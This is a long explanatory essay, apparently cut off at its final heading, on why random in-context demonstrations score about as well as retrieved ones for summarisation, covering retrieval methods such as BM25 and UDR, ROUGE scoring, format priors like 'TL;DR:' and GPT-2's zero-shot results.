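# Why random in-context demonstrations can match retrieved ones for summarisation: format priors from pretraining text

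## Demonstrations, retrieval and how summaries are scored

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from a few worked examples, or demonstrations, placed in its input. The demonstrations do not change the model's parameters. The choice of demonstrations often matters a great deal. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) had a model translate commands such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal notation. It got 7.3 per cent of the commands exactly right with random demonstrations and 52.9 per cent with demonstrations that shared words with the command. On summarisation the effect can nearly disappear. In *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2023) found that random demonstrations did about as well as carefully chosen ones on news articles and Reddit posts, even though careful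 choice helped on most of the other tasks they tried. Either the model needed very little from its examples, or the scores could not measure what it got from them.

### From next-token prediction to a prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole passage breaks down into one prediction per token. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write this for a passage *s* with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ as

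$$p(s) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Pretraining fits the terms on the right. It goes through a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and at each position adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a little more probability. The corpus does not have to be sorted by task. It contains translations, question-and-answer pages and papers with abstracts, and a model cannot predict those well without learning something about how to translate, answer questions and summarise. A model with no training beyond this stage is a base model. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow written instructions.

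To use a base model for a task, one writes the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the standard terms for these prompts. A zero-shot prompt gives a plain-language instruction without demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3.

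Here is a short prompt for summarisation with one demonstration. The articles are invented, and the layout is the one that Li and colleagues used:

> Summarize the text: Heavy rain washed away the only road into Lenford on Sunday night. Engineers expect repairs to take two weeks.
> TL;DR: Flood cuts off Lenford for two weeks.
>
> Summarize the text: Councillors in Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the municipal swimming pool, which has lost money every year since 2019.
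> TL;DR:

The model continues from the last colon. "TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and internet users write it before a summary. Without the Lenford article and its summary, this would be a zero-shot prompt, but it would still be informative because it would contain an instruction and "TL;DR:". A model may have learned from its pretraining corpus to expect a certain kind of text after a certain layout, such as a summary after "TL;DR:". This expectation is a format prior.

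The number of demonstrations is limited by the model's context window, which must also hold the test input and the output. GPT-3 and the models that Rubin and colleagues used had a window of 2,048 tokens. That was enough for dozens of ten-word commands, but a summarisation prompt could hold only a few news stories of several hundred words each.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Demonstrations come from the task's training set, either sampled at random or retrieved by a search that uses the test input as the query.

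The oldest search method still in common use for this is BM25, which counts shared words. For a query *q* and a candidate text *d*, its usual form is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the length of *d*, *L* is the average length of a text in the collection, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants that the user sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few texts contain, so a match on "swimming" in the Harwick article adds much more to the score than a match on "the". The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of long texts, which match more words by chance. Luo and colleagues point out that BM25 doesn't take account of meaning or sentence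 structure. A report on the closure of some public baths could therefore rank near the bottom because it shares no distinctive words with the Harwick article.

Sentence embeddings deal with that case. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns a passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares the vector *u* of the test input with the vector *v* of each candidate, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), and keeps the closest. The candidate about public baths now ranks high. Embeddings do not always improve on BM25, however. On the commands dataset, MTOP, Rubin and colleagues got 48.7 per cent with Sentence-BERT, slightly less than with BM25. Perhaps exact words matter more than general meaning when particular words correspond to particular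 symbols in the output.

Both methods look for resemblance between inputs and take it on trust that a similar example is a useful one. Rubin and colleagues trained a retriever on usefulness itself. Take a training pair, an input *x* with its right output *y*. BM25 first shortlists 50 training pairs whose outputs resemble *y*. A language model then receives each shortlisted pair *d* as a lone demonstration, followed by *x*, and the score of *d* is the probability that the model gives to the right output:

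$$s(d) = P(y \mid d, x)$$

The five pairs with the highest scores become positive examples and the five with the lowest become negative ones. Two small neural networks, one for inputs and one for demonstrations, learn from these labels to produce vectors whose inner product, sim(*x*,*d*), is large when *d* helps with *x*. For a positive example *d*⁺ and a set of negatives *d*ⱼ⁻ the training loss is

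$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,d^{+}))}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,d^{+})) + \sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,d_j^{-}))}$$

and it falls as the positive example pulls ahead of the others. At test time nobody knows the right output, but the retriever no longer needs it. It encodes the test input, finds the demonstrations with the largest inner products, and puts the best of them last, directly before the test input. On MTOP this brought the share of exact answers to 64.2 per cent. One weakness remains: training scores every demonstration alone, while the finished prompt contains several, which may repeat each other.

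Retrieval helps so much on MTOP because the notation consists of bracketed labels that ordinary English does not contain, and a similar command comes with the labels that the answer needs. A news story similar to the Harwick one comes with facts about another town's pool, which the Harwick summary does not need. The training signal also suits summarisation less well, because *y* is only one of many acceptable summaries, and a demonstration is scored by how much more probable it makes that one wording.

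### What the scores count

Four datasets recur in this literature. Each pairs a text with a reference summary, the one against which researchers score a model's output.

- CNN/DailyMail has news stories from the two outlets, with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them.
- XSum has BBC news articles, each with a single sentence that says what the article is about.
- PubMed has biomedical papers with their abstracts; in the version that Li and colleagues used, the input is only the paper's introduction.
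- Reddit has posts from the discussion site, each with a short summary.

The usual score is ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap between the output and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each measure has a recall and a precision. For single words, *Abstractive Summarization of Large Document Collections Using GPT* (2023) defines recall as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the output. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, multiplied by 100.

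Suppose the reference summary for the Harwick article is "The council closed the town pool" and the model writes "The town pool closed". All four of the model's words occur in the reference, which has six, so ROUGE-1 recall is 4/6, precision is 4/4 and F1 is 0.80. The output has three word pairs, "the town", "town pool" and "pool closed", and the first two are among the reference's five. ROUGE-2 recall is therefore 2/5, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 0.50. The longest sequence of words that both share in the same order is "the town pool", since "closed" comes too early in the reference to extend it. ROUGE-L recall is therefore 3/6, precision is 3/4 and F1 is 0.60.

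Two more outputs for the same article show where this goes wrong:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town pool closed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The council saved the town pool | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Harwick will shut its loss-making baths | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The false summary scores highest, and a good one scores zero. Real summaries are longer and always share some words with the reference, so such extreme scores are rarer, but a false summary can still outscore a good one. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) explains that a summary can have the same content as the reference without sharing any words with it. People also disagree about what a summary should include. ROUGE was designed for several references per article, which would reduce both problems, but CNN/DailyMail supplies only one.

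Overlap scores also fall when the reference summaries are notably shorter than the models' summaries, as they were in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025). Every model in that test scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a different measure, which uses embeddings to compare meaning. ROUGE can even rank systems in the opposite order to human judgement. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of specially trained systems with much higher ROUGE scores.

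So a near-tie in ROUGE between random and retrieved demonstrations is weaker evidence of equal quality than a near-tie in exact-match accuracy on MTOP would be. The two sets of summaries may be equally good, or they may differ in ways that word overlap with a single reference does not measure.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" while leaving open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from training, and they described the possibilities as a spectrum. They thought unscrambling words was probably a skill the model picked up on the spot, while translation must come from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps the broad definition of in-context learning but observes that practitioners now often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn something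 new.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave separate names to the two ends, and later work such as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, has kept them. Task recognition means using the prompt to identify a task that the model can already do. Task learning means taking from the demonstrations an input-output rule that the model did not already have. The formal difference lies in the pairing. If recognition is all that is going on, then

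$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The model's prediction depends on what the inputs and outputs look like, not on which output belongs to which input.

Film reviews illustrate the difference between recognising a task and learning one. Each demonstration might be a review followed by "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative". The pretraining corpus is full of text like this, so a model can identify the task and do it tolerably even if some of the labels are wrong. If the wording is removed and the labels are just 0 and 1, with a coin toss for each new prompt deciding which number means praise, the model can't know the mapping from pretraining. Task learning is working out that mapping from the demonstrations.

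When the layout alone is enough to identify the task, recognition amounts to format activation. The "TL;DR:" activates a format prior, and the content of the demonstrations hardly matters. Under a strict definition of recognition, a model that relied on it alone would summarise no worse if every demonstration article were paired with another article's summary.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Even for a model that can already summarise, "TL;DR:" alone doesn't indicate that an XSum summary should be one sentence and a CNN/DailyMail summary a handful of highlights. Demonstrations can show this, and Brown and colleagues list this kind of adjustment, to a particular style of a familiar task, among the intermediate points on their spectrum. But any example from a dataset shows the expected length and style about as well as any other. Random and retrieved demonstrations could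 therefore score the same even when the model used information from them. Testing whether it did requires comparing both with a prompt that has no demonstrations.

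## The 2023 retrieval study and its conjecture

Li and colleagues published their study in May 2023. They mainly wanted to build a better retriever. Earlier trained retrievers, such as the one by Rubin and colleagues, each served a single task. Li and colleagues trained one retriever, the Unified Demonstration Retriever (UDR), on about 40 tasks, from judging film reviews to writing comments for code. They compared it with random choice and existing search methods on more than 30 of those tasks. Their explanation of the summarisation scores is one sentence in the discussion of the results.

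The study almost always used GPT-Neo-2.7B, a base model from the research group EleutherAI, to respond to the prompts. It has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The study also tested some larger models, but not on summarisation, so all the summarisation scores below come from one small model.

### How the retriever learns

Like the retriever of Rubin and colleagues, UDR has one encoder for test inputs and another for demonstrations. Both start from BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. A short instruction such as "Summarize the text:" goes in front of each text, so the same passage gets a different vector for a different task. For an input *x*, a demonstration *z* and an instruction *I*, the similarity is

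$$\mathrm{sim}(x,z) = E_q(I \oplus x)^{\top} E_d(I \oplus z)$$

where *E*_q and *E*_d are the encoders and ⊕ joins two pieces of text.

Training repeats a cycle. For a news article *x* with the reference summary *y*, it goes like this:

1. BM25 searches the training set for candidate demonstrations whose summaries share words with *y*.
2. GPT-Neo scores each candidate by the probability it gives to *y* when that candidate is the only demonstration. The highest score gets rank 1.
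3. The training program draws eight candidates at random and adjusts the encoders so that better-ranked candidates become more similar to *x*.
4. The adjusted retriever searches the whole training set for the 50 demonstrations that are now most similar to *x*. GPT-Neo scores them, and training continues with these new candidates.

The code that Li and colleagues released trains the retriever three times and collects new candidates between the rounds.

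Steps 1 and 2 follow Rubin and colleagues, who then sorted the candidates only into good and bad ones. UDR uses their order as well. Writing *r*(*z*) for the rank of a candidate, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i,j} \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{r(z_i)} - \frac{1}{r(z_j)}\right) \log\left(1 + e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,z_j) - \mathrm{sim}(x,z_i)}\right)$$

The logarithm is large when a worse candidate *z*ⱼ is more similar to *x* than a better one *z*ᵢ. The factor in front of it weights the mistake. This factor is 0.875 for ranks 1 and 8 but 0.018 for ranks 7 and 8, so nearly all of the penalty is for failing to rank the best candidates at the top. A second loss, with a quarter of the weight, pushes the rank-1 candidate above every other candidate in the same training batch.

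The search for new candidates in step 4 could matter particularly for summarisation. The BM25 shortlist contains only examples with similar outputs, and Li and colleagues argue that it can miss a useful example whose output looks different. UDR searches the whole training set, so it can find an article on an unrelated subject that is a good demonstration for another reason, such as the length or style of its summary.

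At test time UDR adds demonstrations until the context window is full and puts the most similar one last.

### The summarisation scores

The appendix gives ROUGE-L as the metric for all three summarisation datasets and exact match for MTOP, the commands dataset. MTOP requires semantic parsing, which means turning a sentence into a formal query.

| Demonstrations chosen by | CNN/DailyMail | PubMed | Reddit | MTOP |
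|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
| BM25 | 18.6 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 52.9 |
| Sentence-BERT | 19.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 48.6 |
| Instructor | 19.0 | 24.8 | 15.3 | 50.5 |
| DR-Target | 19.4 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 49.6 |
| EPR | 20.3 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 64.4 |
| UDR | 21.2 | 26.1 | 16.2 | 66.8 |

Instructor is an embedding model that other researchers trained on 330 tasks. DR-Target is a retriever that learns to find demonstrations whose outputs are similar to the correct output, as measured by BM25. EPR is Rubin and colleagues' retriever. Li and colleagues say they took the random score on MTOP from the EPR paper, but the score there is 7.3, a difference too small to matter here.

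On MTOP, UDR multiplies the random score by ten. On CNN/DailyMail it adds 0.4 points and on Reddit 0.6.

The Reddit gain may be noise. The test set has only 562 posts, and if individual summary scores have a standard deviation of around 10 points, which is a reasonable guess, the standard error of the mean is about 0.4. Li and colleagues also shuffled the same UDR demonstrations ten times, and the Reddit score ranged from 16.2 to 16.8, so reordering the examples changed the score as much as replacing random ones with retrieved ones.

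On CNN/DailyMail, the choice of demonstrations does make a difference, although retrieval hardly helps. Every method except UDR scores below random choice, BM25 by 2.2 points. With 6,379 test articles, the same assumption gives a standard error of about 0.13. The scores span 2.6 points, slightly more than on PubMed.

### What the authors conjectured

Li and colleagues observed a "different trend" on summarisation datasets "like CNN/DailyMail and Reddit", where the methods perform similarly. They conjecture that the language model may already be able to summarise because its pretraining text includes "a lot of '[Article, TL;DR, Abstract]' texts". They reason that random demonstrations can therefore "well activate LM's summarization ability without example-specific information".

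They offer this conjecture in passing and do not test it. The paper does not count articles with summaries in any corpus or report a zero-shot summarisation score. It uses "zero-shot" to mean applying UDR to datasets UDR was not trained on, with demonstrations still in the prompt.

A zero-shot score would have been easy to get and informative, because every summarisation prompt in the study already contains both "Summarize the text:" and "TL;DR:". If GPT-Neo scored 20 on CNN/DailyMail with that layout and no demonstrations, the layout would account for nearly all of the score achieved with demonstrations, and the near-tie would be a case of format activation. If it scored 10, random demonstrations would be adding a great deal that the layout does not provide, perhaps the length of a typical summary. The conjecture is compatible with either result, since the word "activate" leaves open whether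 the demonstrations cause the activation or merely don't interfere with it.

The sentence also supports its claim about the corpus by citing a paper on a different one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, describes training on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages, and reports that models began to learn tasks such as summarisation from it without explicit supervision. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, according to EleutherAI's model card, *GPT-Neo 2.7B*. *The Pile* (2021) describes that corpus as 825 GiB of English text from 22 different sources. The claim may well hold for the Pile, but the cited paper can't establish it.

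On PubMed, all six retrieval methods beat random choice, UDR by 2.5 points on 3,481 test papers. The output is an abstract, one of the formats named in the conjecture, so if a wealth of papers with abstracts made the choice of demonstrations unimportant, the PubMed scores should vary as little as the Reddit scores. Li and colleagues leave PubMed out of their list of examples and do not discuss it.

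The conjecture could be rescued by narrowing it to how often the corpus contains the article first, then the cue, then the summary. In a published paper the abstract comes before the introduction, so a model that learns to predict text from left to right gets more practice at writing an introduction from an abstract than the reverse. "TL;DR:" also rarely appears before an abstract. Comments usually precede the code they describe, too, and retrieval helped a lot on most of the study's code datasets. This version is more exact and easier to test than the original, but it is an amendment made after seeing the scores.

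### A coarse score

Perhaps retrieval improves the summaries in ways that ROUGE-L doesn't measure. If so, people who compare the two sets of summaries should prefer the ones from retrieved demonstrations, or find fewer errors in them, even when the scores are equal. Li and colleagues collected no human ratings.

The contrast with MTOP is certainly due in part to the metrics. The right output for "call Zoey's wife" consists of five labels and the words "Zoey" and "wife". An output with one wrong label scores zero on exact match, but would score 6/7, or 0.86, on a word-overlap metric that counted each label as a word. Some of the failures behind the score of 6.6 with random demonstrations are probably near misses of this kind. The gap between random and retrieved demonstrations would be smaller on an overlap metric, though it's hard to say by how much.

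Still, ROUGE-L was sensitive enough to register a 2.5-point gain on PubMed and a 2.2-point loss on CNN/DailyMail. Retrieval also helped on a task with even more acceptable outputs than news summarisation, in which GPT-Neo wrote the last sentence of a short story given the first four. Li and colleagues scored the endings with BLEU-1, which also counts words shared with a reference, and UDR raised the score from 13.4 to 24.7. A word-overlap score can therefore show a large gain from retrieval even when many outputs are acceptable. ROUGE-L could have missed a small real improvement on CNN/DailyMail, but it would probably have shown one as large as those on the other tasks.

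### Few articles fit in the prompt

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, filled GPT-Neo's 2,048-token window with up to 50 short demonstrations. On average, the window held 41 for MTOP, 28 for BREAK (breaking questions into steps) and 22 for SMCalFlow (a parsing dataset about calendars and similar matters).

Li and colleagues do not give the typical number of demonstrations for summarisation, but one can estimate it. *SummIt* (2023) puts the average CNN/DailyMail article at 766 words and the average summary at 58. At the usual rate of about four tokens for three words, an article and its summary take about 1,100 tokens. One demonstration plus the test article and its summary would take about 2,200, which is too many, so the typical number of demonstrations for an article of average length would be zero.

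The articles in the study were probably shorter than average. Li and colleagues used 155,098 training articles and 6,379 test articles, a little over half of the 287,113 and 11,490 that TensorFlow's *cnn_dailymail* page lists for the full dataset. They give no reason, but a limit on length would explain why both parts shrank by nearly the same proportion. Articles of 400 words would leave room for two demonstrations, and the sample prompt in their appendix shows two, followed by an ellipsis. A fair guess is that each prompt contained one to three demonstrations.

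When a test article is so long that no demonstration fits alongside it, all seven methods produce the same prompt, so their scores must be equal. Such articles pull the methods' averages together regardless of the model's ability to summarise. The CNN/DailyMail test articles can't all be this long, because the methods' averages on that dataset differ.

The other possibility is that one or two demonstrations are too few for their selection to matter. This predicts that the advantage of retrieval on parsing should collapse when the prompt has room for only one example. Rubin and colleagues ran that experiment on BREAK:

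| Demonstrations chosen by | One demonstration | Full window |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| BM25 | 15.2 | 26.0 |
| EPR | 23.0 | 31.9 |

With one demonstration, EPR still beats random choice by 21.9 points, about a quarter less than its 30.2-point lead when the window is full. If anything, selection ought to matter more when there is little space, since a random sample of 40 commands may include a relevant one by luck and a sample of two rarely will. Li and colleagues found something similar on four other tasks, where two demonstrations from UDR beat eight from BM25 or EPR.

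None of those tasks has inputs as long as a news article, so the limited context window could still partly explain the near-tie. Repeating the CNN/DailyMail comparison on a model with a much longer window would test this directly. If lack of space caused the near-tie, retrieved demonstrations should outperform random ones as the number of demonstrations grows.

### Similar articles do not have similar summaries

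A model can do well on MTOP by copying the formal structure of a similar command and changing the names. To measure how often this happens, Rubin and colleagues masked the words that came from the command itself and compared the remaining structure of each output with the structures in the prompt. The structure matched a demonstration in 84.5 per cent of outputs. Of these, 71.6 per cent were correct, compared with 23.4 per cent of the outputs with a new structure.

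A summary contains much less to copy. Li and colleagues illustrate the CNN/DailyMail prompt with an article on the Palestinian Authority joining the International Criminal Court. One of the demonstrations is about the same court opening an inquiry into attacks in Palestinian territories. The two articles are closely related, but the demonstration's summary covers an American call for negotiations and what an inquiry allows the court to do, little of which belongs in a summary of the first article.

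On this view, the gain from retrieval depends on how much of the right output the model can take from a similar example, which is separate from whether it already knows the task. The same study's results on SST-2 are evidence for this distinction. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the prompt has the model complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible". Any large corpus of web text is surely full of reviews that end in a verdict, so if familiarity were enough to make random demonstrations sufficient, they should nearly match retrieved ones here. But GPT-Neo got 57.7 per cent with random demonstrations, not far above guessing, compared with 74.1 with BM25 and 92.4 with UDR. A review that resembles the test review often has the same label, so the model can copy the label from it.

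Flat scores can also occur when the model cannot do the task. In ComV, the model picks which of two statements goes against common sense. With demonstrations chosen at random or by BM25, Sentence-BERT, Instructor or EPR, it scored between 49.9 and 50.9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Only UDR did better, with 63.9. The tie among the other five is therefore not evidence that GPT-Neo learned the task in pretraining. On COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, the scores are just as flat but lie between 71.2 and 73.2, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is more plausible there that the model already had the ability from pretraining. Summarisation has no equivalent guessing rate. The nearest baseline is a summary made of the article's opening sentences, and Li and colleagues report no score for one.

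If this explanation is right, retrieval should help in proportion to how much the summaries in the prompt overlap with the reference summary. PubMed fits this prediction reasonably well, because abstracts of clinical trials tend to follow a fixed order and share many stock phrases. The abstract of a similar study is therefore a usable template, while the highlights of a similar news story are not. Nobody has reported these overlaps for the study's prompts.

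The DR-Target scores are the closest thing to a test, and they are mixed. This retriever is trained to find demonstrations with similar outputs, so it should do well if similar outputs are what helps. On CNN/DailyMail it beats BM25 by 0.8 points but is 1.4 below random choice. On Reddit it is 0.4 above random choice, which is within the noise, and on PubMed it does no better than most of the others. However, DR-Target selects demonstrations using only the article, so a cleaner experiment would search with the reference summary itself. Rubin and colleagues did the equivalent on MTOP, where BM25 rose from 52.9 to 58.9 when it searched with the correct output instead of the command. If searching with the reference summary still failed to beat random demonstrations on CNN/DailyMail, the lack of similar summaries could not be the main reason for the near-tie.

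### Distraction by similar articles

Having nothing to copy would explain why BM25 fails to beat random choice, but not why it does 2.2 points worse. The original conjecture does not explain that gap either, because it implies that the content of the demonstrations should hardly matter.

One possible cause is that similar articles distract the model. Copying from demonstrations works well on MTOP, but it can cause errors when the demonstration is about a nearly identical event. In the example of the criminal court, GPT-Neo might write that the court had opened an inquiry, which is true of the demonstration but not of the test article. A random article about football carries little of this risk, because its details would be improbable in a summary about a court.

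The order of the scores on CNN/DailyMail fits the conjecture. The three methods that search by resemblance between articles score lowest, from 18.6 to 19.2, while EPR and UDR score 20.3 and 21.2. EPR and UDR learn from the probability that GPT-Neo assigns to the correct summary, so they learn to avoid articles that mislead the model. On PubMed, though, BM25 beats random choice by 0.9 points. If distraction also occurs there, the benefit of a similar abstract must outweigh it.

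The number of demonstrations is a possible confounder. If BM25 tends to pick longer articles than random sampling does, fewer fit in the window, and the loss could come from having one demonstration instead of two. Li and colleagues do not report how many demonstrations each method used. Fixing the number and total length of demonstrations would settle this, because any loss that remained should be due to distraction rather than lack of space.

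Random demonstrations can also lower a model's score. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving recent models three randomly chosen worked solutions before a maths problem with simply asking them to solve it step by step. With the random solutions, accuracy fell from 87.5 to 68.1 per cent for Ministral 3 and rose from 67.7 to 77.9 per cent for Gemma 4. These are instruction-tuned models on a very different task, so the numbers do not apply to GPT-Neo. But they are a reason not to assume that GPT-Neo's score of 20.8 on CNN/DailyMail with random demonstrations is higher than its score would be with none.

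Anyone with the outputs could also test the distraction explanation. If distraction accounts for the 2.2 points, names and numbers that occur in a demonstration but not in the test article should appear in the summaries more often with BM25 than with random choice.

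## Prompting a summary with "TL;DR:" and other cues

The zero-shot score is missing for GPT-Neo, but Radford and colleagues measured it for GPT-2 four years before Li and colleagues' study. Their result bears on the conjecture because GPT-2 was a base model and the prompt contained only an article and a cue. Otherwise it is mostly of historical interest, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and its summaries were bad.

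### The GPT-2 experiment

Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of CNN/DailyMail articles and had the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 100 tokens. They used top-k sampling with *k* = 2, drawing each token at random from the two most probable ones, which produced less repetition and copying than always taking the most probable token. They took the first three sentences of the output as the summary and compared it with the model's output without the cue, the article's first three sentences, and three sentences picked from the article at random.

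| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

Removing the "TL;DR:" cue lowers GPT-2's score by 6.4 points on average. GPT-2 was not trained separately on summarisation, so it must have learned from its pretraining corpus that a different kind of text follows "TL;DR:". The model still scores 15 points without the cue, presumably because a continuation of a news story repeats the story's names and subject.

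The baseline also has no cue at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether "TL;DR:" in particular matters. Perhaps any phrase that marks the end of the article would recover some of the 6.4 points. A stricter control would put a different cue after the same text. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which is about steering models through their internal activations, has prompts in which the same Reddit posts end in "TL;DR:" in one version and "Elaborate:" in the other.

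Sentences picked at random from the article score within half a point of GPT-2 on average and slightly ahead of it on ROUGE-2. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-2, since copied sentences keep the journalist's own phrases, which the highlights often reuse. Still, GPT-2 scored ten points below the article's opening. Radford and colleagues called its summarisation "rudimentary" and noted that it often focused on material from late in the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

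Some articles were also too long for GPT-2's 1,024-token window, which the average article, at 766 words, nearly fills. Radford and colleagues do not say which part they cut. If they cut the beginning, the model never received the sentences that score best. This is probably not the main reason for the low score, because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got much the same result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* when they gave a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model the first 500 tokens of each article followed by "TL;DR:". Its average ROUGE was 20.6.

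They also checked 30 of the summaries by hand and found that the article supported every statement in only 6. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail's own summaries, the same model scored 31.1, and 19 of 30 summaries were accurate.

On Reddit posts, fine-tuning made much less difference. The average rose from 10.6 to 11.9 and the number of accurate summaries from 6 to 8. Such small gains would make sense if the model had already learned from Reddit users what to write after "TL;DR:", or if the task was too hard for it with or without fine-tuning. The second explanation seems at least as good, since 22 of 30 summaries were still inaccurate after fine-tuning.

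### Why leave the demonstrations out?

Write *S* for a model's average score, *x* for the article, *c* for the cue and *D* for the demonstrations. The gain from a full few-shot prompt then splits into two parts:

$$S(D,x,c) - S(x) = \big[S(x,c) - S(x)\big] + \big[S(D,x,c) - S(x,c)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cue, which is 6.4 points for GPT-2. The second is the effect of adding demonstrations. Under format activation, this effect should be close to zero, but comparing one choice of *D* with another doesn't measure it.

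A prompt with only a cue is the cleanest test of a format prior because it contains no example summary to imitate, so anything summary-like in the output has to come from the model's parameters.

This result doesn't show which pretraining texts taught GPT-2 to associate "TL;DR:" with summaries. The model could have learned the association from posts that end in a summary, or partly from pages that explain what the abbreviation means. A low score also doesn't show how well the model can summarise, because a good summariser given a poor cue can score the same as a weaker one given a better cue.

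*Coherence boosting* (2021) has some evidence that the score understates the skill. It reports an experiment on the largest GPT-2 that left the parameters and the cue alone and changed only how the program chose each next token *w*. The program computed two probabilities for *w*, one from the full prompt plus the summary so far, and one from the summary so far without the article. It then combined them:

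$$\log p'(w) = (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{full}}(w) + \alpha \log p_{\text{short}}(w) + \text{constant}$$

Setting α = −0.5 lowers the score of words that are likely merely because they fit the last few words, and raises the score of words that the article makes likely. On CNN/DailyMail this raised ROUGE-1 from 26.7 to 29.9 and the average of the three measures from 19.5 to 22.1. On XSum the best setting added only about 0.2 points of ROUGE-1. The paper attributes the difference to CNN/DailyMail's informative opening sentences, which GPT-2 otherwise tends to underuse. Part of the gain may therefore come from using the opening more, a modest skill that "TL;DR:" with ordinary sampling had not brought out.

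GPT-2's ROUGE-L of 26.6 without demonstrations and the larger GPT-Neo's 20.8 with random ones are probably on different scales. Many papers on CNN/DailyMail compute ROUGE-L one reference sentence at a time and add up the matches, which gives much higher values than treating the summary as a single sequence. If Li and colleagues used the single-sequence method, a fair guess for GPT-2's score on their scale is about 20. This conversion is rough because the models and the selections of articles differ, but it makes it plausible that the cue accounts for most of GPT-Neo's score and the demonstrations for little.

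### "Zero-shot" prompts that contained examples

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a later OpenAI paper, trained models on people's preferences between summaries. Its "zero-shot" baseline used base models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the paper seems at first to offer the same measurement on better models.

The method was few-shot in the usual sense. According to the appendix, they started each prompt with as many articles and high-quality summaries as would fit in 1,999 tokens, then added the new article and "TL;DR:". They credit the method to Radford and colleagues, who put example pairs in GPT-2's prompts for translation and question answering but not for summarisation.

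People rated the news summaries from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Overall rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.11 | 141 |
| Base model, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.60 | 142 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Reference summary | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

On the raters' scale, a 4 is an okay summary with a lot of room for improvement. The references scored higher partly because they were longer, and raters preferred longer summaries. The larger base model's ratings were about 0.3 higher for each extra 100 characters, so its summaries might have reached 5.1 at the length of the references.

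The base models also copied a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the word pairs in each base model's summaries appeared in the article in the same order, compared with 37 per cent for the reference summaries. Copying is a sensible way to summarise news accurately, but it means a model can get a respectable rating without much ability to condense.

The larger base model did slightly better on news than the same model after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. The prompt's examples may have taught the base model about news summaries, or it may not have needed the fine-tuning. A run with "TL;DR:" and no examples would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports ratings only for prompts with examples. These ratings therefore can't be used to estimate the size of either bracket in the equation above.

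### Filling in a page title

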